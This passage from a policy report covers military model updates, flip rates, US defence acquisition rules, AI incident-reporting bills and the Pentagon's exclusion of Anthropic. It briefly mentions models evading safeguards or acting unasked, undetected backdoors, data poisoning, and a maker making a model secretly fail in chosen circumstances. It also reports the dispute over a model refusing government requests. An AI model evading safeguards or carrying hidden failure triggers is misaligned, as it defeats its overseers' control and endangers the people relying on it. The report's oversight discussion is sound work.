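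Ensembles reduced both errors and flips, but the aircraft could not run one. At 60 milliseconds per network, 16 networks would need almost a second for each picture, and the camera allows a tenth of that. *ELODI* trains a single network to imitate the ensemble. In Ricci and colleagues' main ImageNet experiment with added categories, it reduced negative flips from 9.15 to 7.61 per cent. Their method reached 6.09 per cent, with a slightly lower overall error than a model trained without either method. It raises the new categories' scores during training, so the network has to learn wider margins for the old categories, and removes the increase afterwards. It needs an extra training run because it also learns from a second, independently trained new model.

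*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) takes a simpler approach and mixes the old and new weights. The simplest version is $(1-a)\,w_{\text{old}} + a\,w_{\text{new}}$, where $a = 0$ leaves the old model unchanged and $a = 1$ gives the full update. The developer looks for a mix that keeps the new model's accuracy with fewer flips. This takes little extra computation, but both models must have the same structure.

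Editing only a few weights can change a model's output on inputs the edit was not meant to affect. A common kind of edit, used mostly to correct single facts in language models, replaces a layer's weights $W$ with $W + uk^{\top}$, where $k$ represents the input to correct and $u$ the correction. The layer's output for any other input $x$ then changes by $u\,(k \cdot x)$, which is zero only if $x$ has nothing in common with $k$. A striped truck and a green one have much in common, so an edit for one would probably affect the other.

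The army could also keep both models. Sheng and Lu showed in a small demonstration that a system can send risky inputs back to the old version. This needs no change to the training, but the system has to store both models and run both on some inputs. It also depends on warning signs that vary from one update to the next.

### New terrain, weather and sensors

A change in conditions can affect a model's performance more than an update does. The person detector in *Moving Like a Human* lost less than one point to good compression, but it found 80 per cent of people who were 32 to 72 pixels tall and only 59 per cent of those who were 12 to 20 pixels tall. Someone who appears 48 pixels tall at 50 metres appears 16 pixels tall at 150 metres, so flying further away could reduce detection far more than compression did. The figures in the test were pasted into real aerial video and may be easier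 or harder to detect than real people.

The satellite-image part of WILDS, a public benchmark from 2021, gives some idea of how much a change of terrain affects accuracy. A standard network had to classify the use of buildings and land in pictures taken later than those it had trained on. It was right about 53 per cent of the time overall, but only about 32 per cent in Africa, its worst region. Fog, snow or a new camera could reduce a military detector's accuracy as much, but armies have little reason to publish such figures. An update that passes every comparison on last year's pictures may therefore still fail in a new theatre.

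### Which updates an army can treat as small

On this evidence, the army can treat a full-precision conversion as a small change once it has confirmed that the answers match on a few thousand stored pictures. Eight-bit compression can count as small if accuracy holds in every condition, few borderline answers change, and the test uses the exact file and chip that will fly. A new threshold doesn't change the scores, so the army can calculate its effect from stored scores without new flights. A new prompt needs broad tests even if it is one sentence long. Retraining, fine-tuning, new categories, a new base model and a supplier's upgrade all count as large changes until tests show otherwise, because each can change answers unrelated to its purpose.

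The percentages from public benchmarks do not carry over directly, since a network that is wrong on a quarter of everyday photographs has more room for new mistakes than a good truck detector. *Positive-Congruent Training* offers a fairer basis for comparison, which divides the negative flip rate by the rate to expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

$$\frac{\mathrm{NFR}}{(1-E_{\text{old}})\,E_{\text{new}}}$$

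Here $E$ is a model's error rate. For the updates in the first table, the ratio is 24 per cent with more training pictures, 30 per cent for a plain repeat and 42 per cent with more categories. For the army's detector, whose error fell from 8 to 6 per cent, the denominator is 5.5 per cent. If the same ratios held, retraining would turn between 13 and 23 of every 1,000 pictures from right to wrong, fewer than the 25 in the invented example.

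The real figure could be higher, because a small truck under a net is a hard case. Dutta and colleagues found that one compression method changed 8 to 16 per cent of answers on a hard test and 3 to 6 per cent on an easy one.

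## Can defence buyers get the records and tests they ask for?

The contractor holds most of the files and records that the army needs to compare two releases or trace a bad batch of labels. It will usually hand over only what a contract or the law requires. The army's access therefore depends largely on whether the official who drafts the contract knows what to ask for and whether the contractor can refuse.

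### Planning an invented targeting programme

The Pentagon's main route for buying software, the Software Acquisition Pathway, begins with a planning phase in which a programme office writes the documents that guide the purchase. These include a test strategy, a cybersecurity strategy and a plan for the rights the government needs in the supplier's data and software. Lugo and Davis asked whether the rules tell the office clearly enough what to write in these documents when the product has a learned component.

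They invented two programmes and took both through the same planning steps. One runs on hardware near the front with unreliable links, and combines camera images, radar and signals intelligence to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-saving routes for aircraft. They rated the rules for each of five concerns as explicit (a direct order, role, trigger or content requirement), partial (relevant but too vague to follow in a repeatable way) or absent. They judged the rules generally sufficient on all five for the route planner, but rated them lower for the targeting programme.

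| Concern | Rating | What the rules cover | What they leave vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Explicit | Performance criteria for variable behaviour, and the operating envelope | Little, if the office finds the supplementary guidance |
| Data and data rights | Partial | Protecting data and planning early for rights | Provenance, label quality, dataset versions, data for retraining |
| Security and traceability | Partial | Security tests and supplier risks throughout service | A record linking each release to its data, weights, code and settings |
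| Lifecycle management | Partial | Monitoring and update terms after the contract is signed | Signs of drift, and triggers for retraining and new approval |
| Human oversight | Partial | Accountability and limits on use | A required document or review to check that operators can override the system |

The good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office. A buying office that reads only the core rules might plan tests suited to software such as a route planner, which has one correct output for each input.

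The gap in traceability would matter most after an accident. Suppose the seventh release of the targeting system recommends a civilian bus as a target. The office has secured its servers, as the rules require, but nobody had to record which pictures, settings and weights went into that release. Lugo and Davis warn that investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a code exploit, poisoned data, a compromised model or an untrusted upstream part. The office also could not confidently return to a known good version, because it would not know which parts that version combined.

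The rules do not require a threshold for retraining a model, so each office has to think of one or accept the contractor's. An office could write, for example, that the contractor must retrain the model if more than 4 per cent of 400 confirmed boxes are wrong. The rules are also unclear about when a new model needs fresh approval. Lugo and Davis fear that offices will treat a materially different model as an ordinary software update and skip the performance checks.

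A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, offers useful contract terms for this stage, including test data that the agency controls, independent evaluation, rollback, and standards that a new version must meet before use. But it does not apply to AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system, and a targeting system would probably count as one. A programme office can still copy the terms into its contract, but may have to bargain for them.

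The author with experience of defence buying assigned all the ratings alone, so nobody knows whether a second reader would agree. Both programmes are fictional, and the study stops at the end of planning. A capable office could fill every gap itself, and the study cannot show what real offices put into contracts or what suppliers deliver.

The rules have also changed since Lugo and Davis collected them in November 2025. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires provenance records for software builds, although it may not cover model weights. Lugo and Davis also left out the Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI, which requires programme managers to set criteria for new operational tests after fielding. So the gaps are probably somewhat narrower than the ratings suggest.

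Lugo and Davis propose adding an AI track to the existing pathway. The track would require an annex on training and test data, a chain of records linking data versions to weights, and written triggers for monitoring, retraining, rollback and new approval. It would mostly help offices with little machine-learning experience, since expert offices can already ask for all of this.

### What officials told Congress's auditors

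The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the government for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its policy on responsible AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about ten selected uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. These included automatic target recognition.

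Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after fielding, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI principles. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) goes further, reporting that none of the requirements in those four projects matched the principles.

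If the ten projects had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. GAO selected the projects, so that range does not apply to the other 368. Some projects were at an early stage, and an official may not know about monitoring because a colleague is responsible for it. Still, drift alarms need logs and confirmed outcomes, and an official who doesn't know whether there will be monitoring may not have asked the contractor for either.

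The principles on monitoring come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the memo is not a department instruction, although the Pentagon has signalled that its staff should follow it. Programmes are therefore not strictly required to comply with it.

The office that could help programmes with this is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete. A council through which the services share advice did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Four parts of the department told GAO that closer collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

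GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both but had carried out neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. This makes the findings of Lugo and Davis more worrying, because vague rules do less harm when a programme office can consult someone who understands retraining triggers.

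### Deadlines in the 2026 defence act

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to do some of this work. Three sections of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, directly concern learned components.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Pentagon to have a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must address tampering, supply-chain attacks and model files that run malicious code, and must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Pentagon must also review its current practices and report any gaps to Congress.

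U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to draw up a security framework and then change its contract rules, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must address data poisoning, tampering and insider threats. The section expressly covers weights, training data and the software that evaluates a model, so a contractor could not argue that weights are exempt under it because they are not software.

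But a duty to protect training data does not oblige a contractor to show it to the customer. Under Section 1513, the contractor might have to secure the pictures of striped trucks and vet everyone who handles them, but could still refuse to let the army see the labels. The Pentagon must also weigh the security benefits against slower AI development, so suppliers will have grounds to object to expensive requirements.

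U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) comes closest to making tests compulsory. A team under the CDAO must write a standard method for assessing models, covering performance, documentation, test procedures and how long a validation lasts. The method must let the Pentagon use other federal agencies' assessments, which should reduce repeated work. The Pentagon must then assess all its "major" AI systems.

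A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, among other conditions. An army with 200 surveillance aircraft and two operators for each would have 400 users, so its truck detector could go unassessed unless analysts who read the output also counted as users. An office chatbot would easily qualify. The section also does not explicitly require a new assessment for a new version, although the team could require one when it sets the validation periods.

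| Due date | Section | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | 1533 | Set up the assessment team |
| 16 June 2026 | 1512 | Put the security policy into effect |
| 16 June 2026 | 1513 | Report to Congress on progress with the contractor framework |
| 31 August 2026 | 1512 | Report to Congress on the review of current practices |
| 1 January 2027 | 1533 | Name lead organisations for AI applications |
| 1 June 2027 | 1533 | Finish the assessment method |
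| 1 January 2028 | 1533 | Finish assessing major AI systems |

The dates for the first four duties have passed. The reports go to congressional committees, and none of the three sections requires the Pentagon to publish them. A lack of published reports therefore doesn't show that the department missed a deadline, and a contractor or an ally may have no way to find out whether it did. Section 1513 also sets no date for the framework or the change to contract rules. It requires only a progress report by June, so it could be a long time before contractors have a binding duty.

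### Who owns the weights and the pictures

Until such duties exist, buyers have to rely mainly on their contracts. Under the usual US defence clauses, the government's rights in technical data and custom software depend mainly on who paid to develop them. If the government paid for everything, it can use and share the result as it likes. If both sides paid, it can normally use the result for government purposes. If the supplier paid, the government's rights are much narrower. Commercial software generally comes with the seller's ordinary licence.

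A buyer can have the right to use a record without having a copy of it. The army could have full rights in the labels that firm Y made and still have no file of labels, because nobody listed the file as something to deliver. Lugo and Davis describe a similar problem, in which a programme secures enough rights to field its first version but lacks the label records and dataset documentation it needs to retrain. Once the enemy repaints his trucks and the army needs to retrain the model, it may have to pay the original contractor whatever the contractor asks.

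Different parties would hold rights to different parts of the truck detector. Some pictures come from the army's own flights and others from allies who set conditions on their use. The base model has a public licence. The contractor may have paid for its own training software and charged the army for the retraining. Clauses written for drawings and source code do not clearly settle these rights, so the army would do better to name the full-size weights, the picture lists, the labels and the training settings in the contract, with a delivery date for each.

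With a hosted model, the customer buys access and the supplier normally decides when to change or retire a version. The customer can ask for advance notice, a period in which both versions run, and permission to test the new version before switching. It can also ask for a copy on a government network, so that changes to the supplier's public service do not reach that copy automatically. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new commercial models weakens its bargaining position by leaving less time to negotiate better terms.

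Buyers are also more likely to get the records and tests they ask for when the supplier depends on their business. A small firm that sells truck detectors to one army will probably accept an inspection, while a company with millions of civilian customers can refuse one without much harm to its business.

### What an inspection would expose

Suppliers have good reason to be cautious about sharing models and training records. Anyone with a copy of a commercial model's weights can run the model without paying and can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. A list of training data may show competitors how the supplier got its results, and may show lawyers whose copyrighted or private material it used. Each inspector with access could also leak the files or have them stolen.

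These arguments are weaker for a detector on an aircraft. The army already has the compressed weights, and an enemy who shoots down an aircraft and recovers the chip may get them too. The contractor can still claim secrecy for the full-size weights and its training methods, but it has little reason to stop the army from testing the compressed version.

Inspection can also reveal the buyer's secret test set to the supplier. To test a hosted model, the army has to send its questions or pictures to the supplier's computers, where the supplier could keep them and train on them. The army could avoid this by running the model on a government network, or both sides could use a sealed room where the army's inspectors run their tests and take away only the scores. Scores are enough to decide whether to accept a release, but they will not help the army find a mislabelled batch of training data, so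 the contract should also specify when inspectors may look at the training records.

### Bills on reporting incidents

An inspection shows the state of a model on the day of the visit, so the buyer relies on the supplier to report later problems. US defence contracts require many contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects protected defence information. This requirement would cover the theft of the army's pictures from the contractor's server, but probably not a labeller's mistake or a model that starts behaving strangely.

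The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, a bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, would go further for the largest suppliers. It would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

- A supplier would have to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering it.
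- It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, starting when it discovers that the problem is material.
- It would have to tell the Pentagon about its security measures, who has access to the weights and training, any sabotage of data or models, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked.
- At least once every 90 days, it would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

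These duties would give the Pentagon information that it cannot get by testing a finished model, especially the list of people who could have altered the weights. But the reporting deadline runs only from when the supplier discovers a problem. A backdoor that nobody has noticed would go unreported, and a supplier that is slow to decide whether strange behaviour is "material" would have longer to report it. A company that releases a model every month could also release three models between certificates.

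The threshold would exclude most small firms, including the kind that might build the truck detector. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four frontier AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, so those companies look like the intended targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's $708 million labelling contract is also large enough, although the bill's other conditions might exclude a company that labels pictures but builds no models.

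On 8 October 2026 the bill was still a proposal in the Senate. Even if it became law, the defence secretary would have 180 days to issue the regulations.

Gillibrand had introduced a broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would also require reports within 72 hours or seven days, depending on the incident. A report would have to state whether anyone had accessed or altered the weights or data. This would help an army decide whether to ground its aircraft, because weights can be copied without being altered.

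Congress could also put reporting duties into the defence authorisation act for 2027. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes language in the act that would require AI contractors to report possible insider threats. A milder amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance on insider threats within 180 days and assess the risk within a year. A senator's description and a draft amendment are weak evidence of what the final act will require.

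### The exclusion of Anthropic

The strongest step a buyer can take is to exclude a supplier. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the Pentagon did this to Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

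Negotiations failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal determination followed on 3 March under two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) and Section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the armed forces.

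Both laws let the Pentagon keep a source out of contracts and subcontracts, so a designation also affects companies that never deal with Anthropic on the government's behalf. A contractor that used Claude in the surveillance aircraft's software might have to replace it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department had already told certain contractors to remove Anthropic's products from some systems and deliverables.

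The government argued that it could not rely on a model that might refuse to work during an operation, because people could die as a result. According to Steptoe, it gave two examples. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that the model would not answer, and the company had said that an operation the Pentagon might carry out would break its terms of use. The government also argued that the software was "subject to manipulation" by its maker.

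Anthropic defended its exception for weapons by saying that current frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians (quoted in Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). In court, the company argued that the law required malicious intent, that the Pentagon had other reasonable options, and that the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the problems behind the refusals.

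Courts have ruled differently under the two laws. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation under Section 3252. It found that the law required a bad motive, that Anthropic had none, and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the designation under FASCSA (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

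The wording of the laws helps explain the difference. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. FASCSA refers to "any person" and includes manipulation as well as sabotage. The appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon's decision only had to be reasonable and that FASCSA did not require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA did require hostile intent.

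Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons for it later. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance.

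### Exclusion and tampering

"Supply-chain risk" covers more in this ruling than in most technical work on tampering. Engineers check a model's signature to find out whether somebody secretly changed the model between its maker and its user, while the appeals court considered the maker's own influence. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

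A signature would not reduce that risk, because it would only confirm that the model came from Anthropic. The court's reasoning could apply to many other suppliers, since almost every maker of a learned component also trains it and can offer updates. However, the court also relied on the refusals and on Anthropic's stated limits. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

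Whoever controls a model's training could make it fail in chosen circumstances, either openly or in secret, and the same precautions help in both cases. An army can test which requests a model refuses, keep a fixed version on its own network and have a second supplier ready. Excluding a company removes the risk from that company's models, but the army still needs the same records and tests from the replacement supplier.

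The threat of designation could lead suppliers to disclose less or more. The former officials fear that companies will avoid building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. A supplier might also say less about what its model refuses to do. But a supplier that knows the Pentagon can exclude it may instead answer questions more fully. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

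### What allies can demand

JSP 936, the British defence ministry's rules on AI, binds the ministry's own teams, but it binds a supplier only when a team writes the rules' requirements into a contract. British defence contracts can require suppliers to meet cyber security standards and report incidents, and under the Procurement Act 2023 ministers can bar a company on national security grounds. None of this automatically gives the ministry a supplier's training data.

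Lugo and Davis cite the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI law as examples of laws that place more explicit duties on suppliers. Both laws exempt AI that is solely for defence. A European ministry that buys a commercial language model can read the summary of training data that the EU act requires the model's maker to publish, but it cannot use the act to demand a list of the images used to train a truck detector built solely for defence.

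Many allies buy the same American models as the Pentagon but spend less on them, so they will rarely get better terms on their own. Lugo and Davis note that partner countries have used American buying practice as a reference for their own reforms, which could spread its gaps as well as its strengths. Allies could jointly ask for the same contract terms, or share test results so that a supplier faces only one set of inspectors.

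A country has more control when it owns the data. Ukraine can set conditions on the use of its combat footage because its allies want the footage and cannot easily get it elsewhere. An army that collects its own pictures can hash each batch before the contractor sees it. If the army also pays for the labelling directly, it will have the labels and know which firm made them without asking the contractor.
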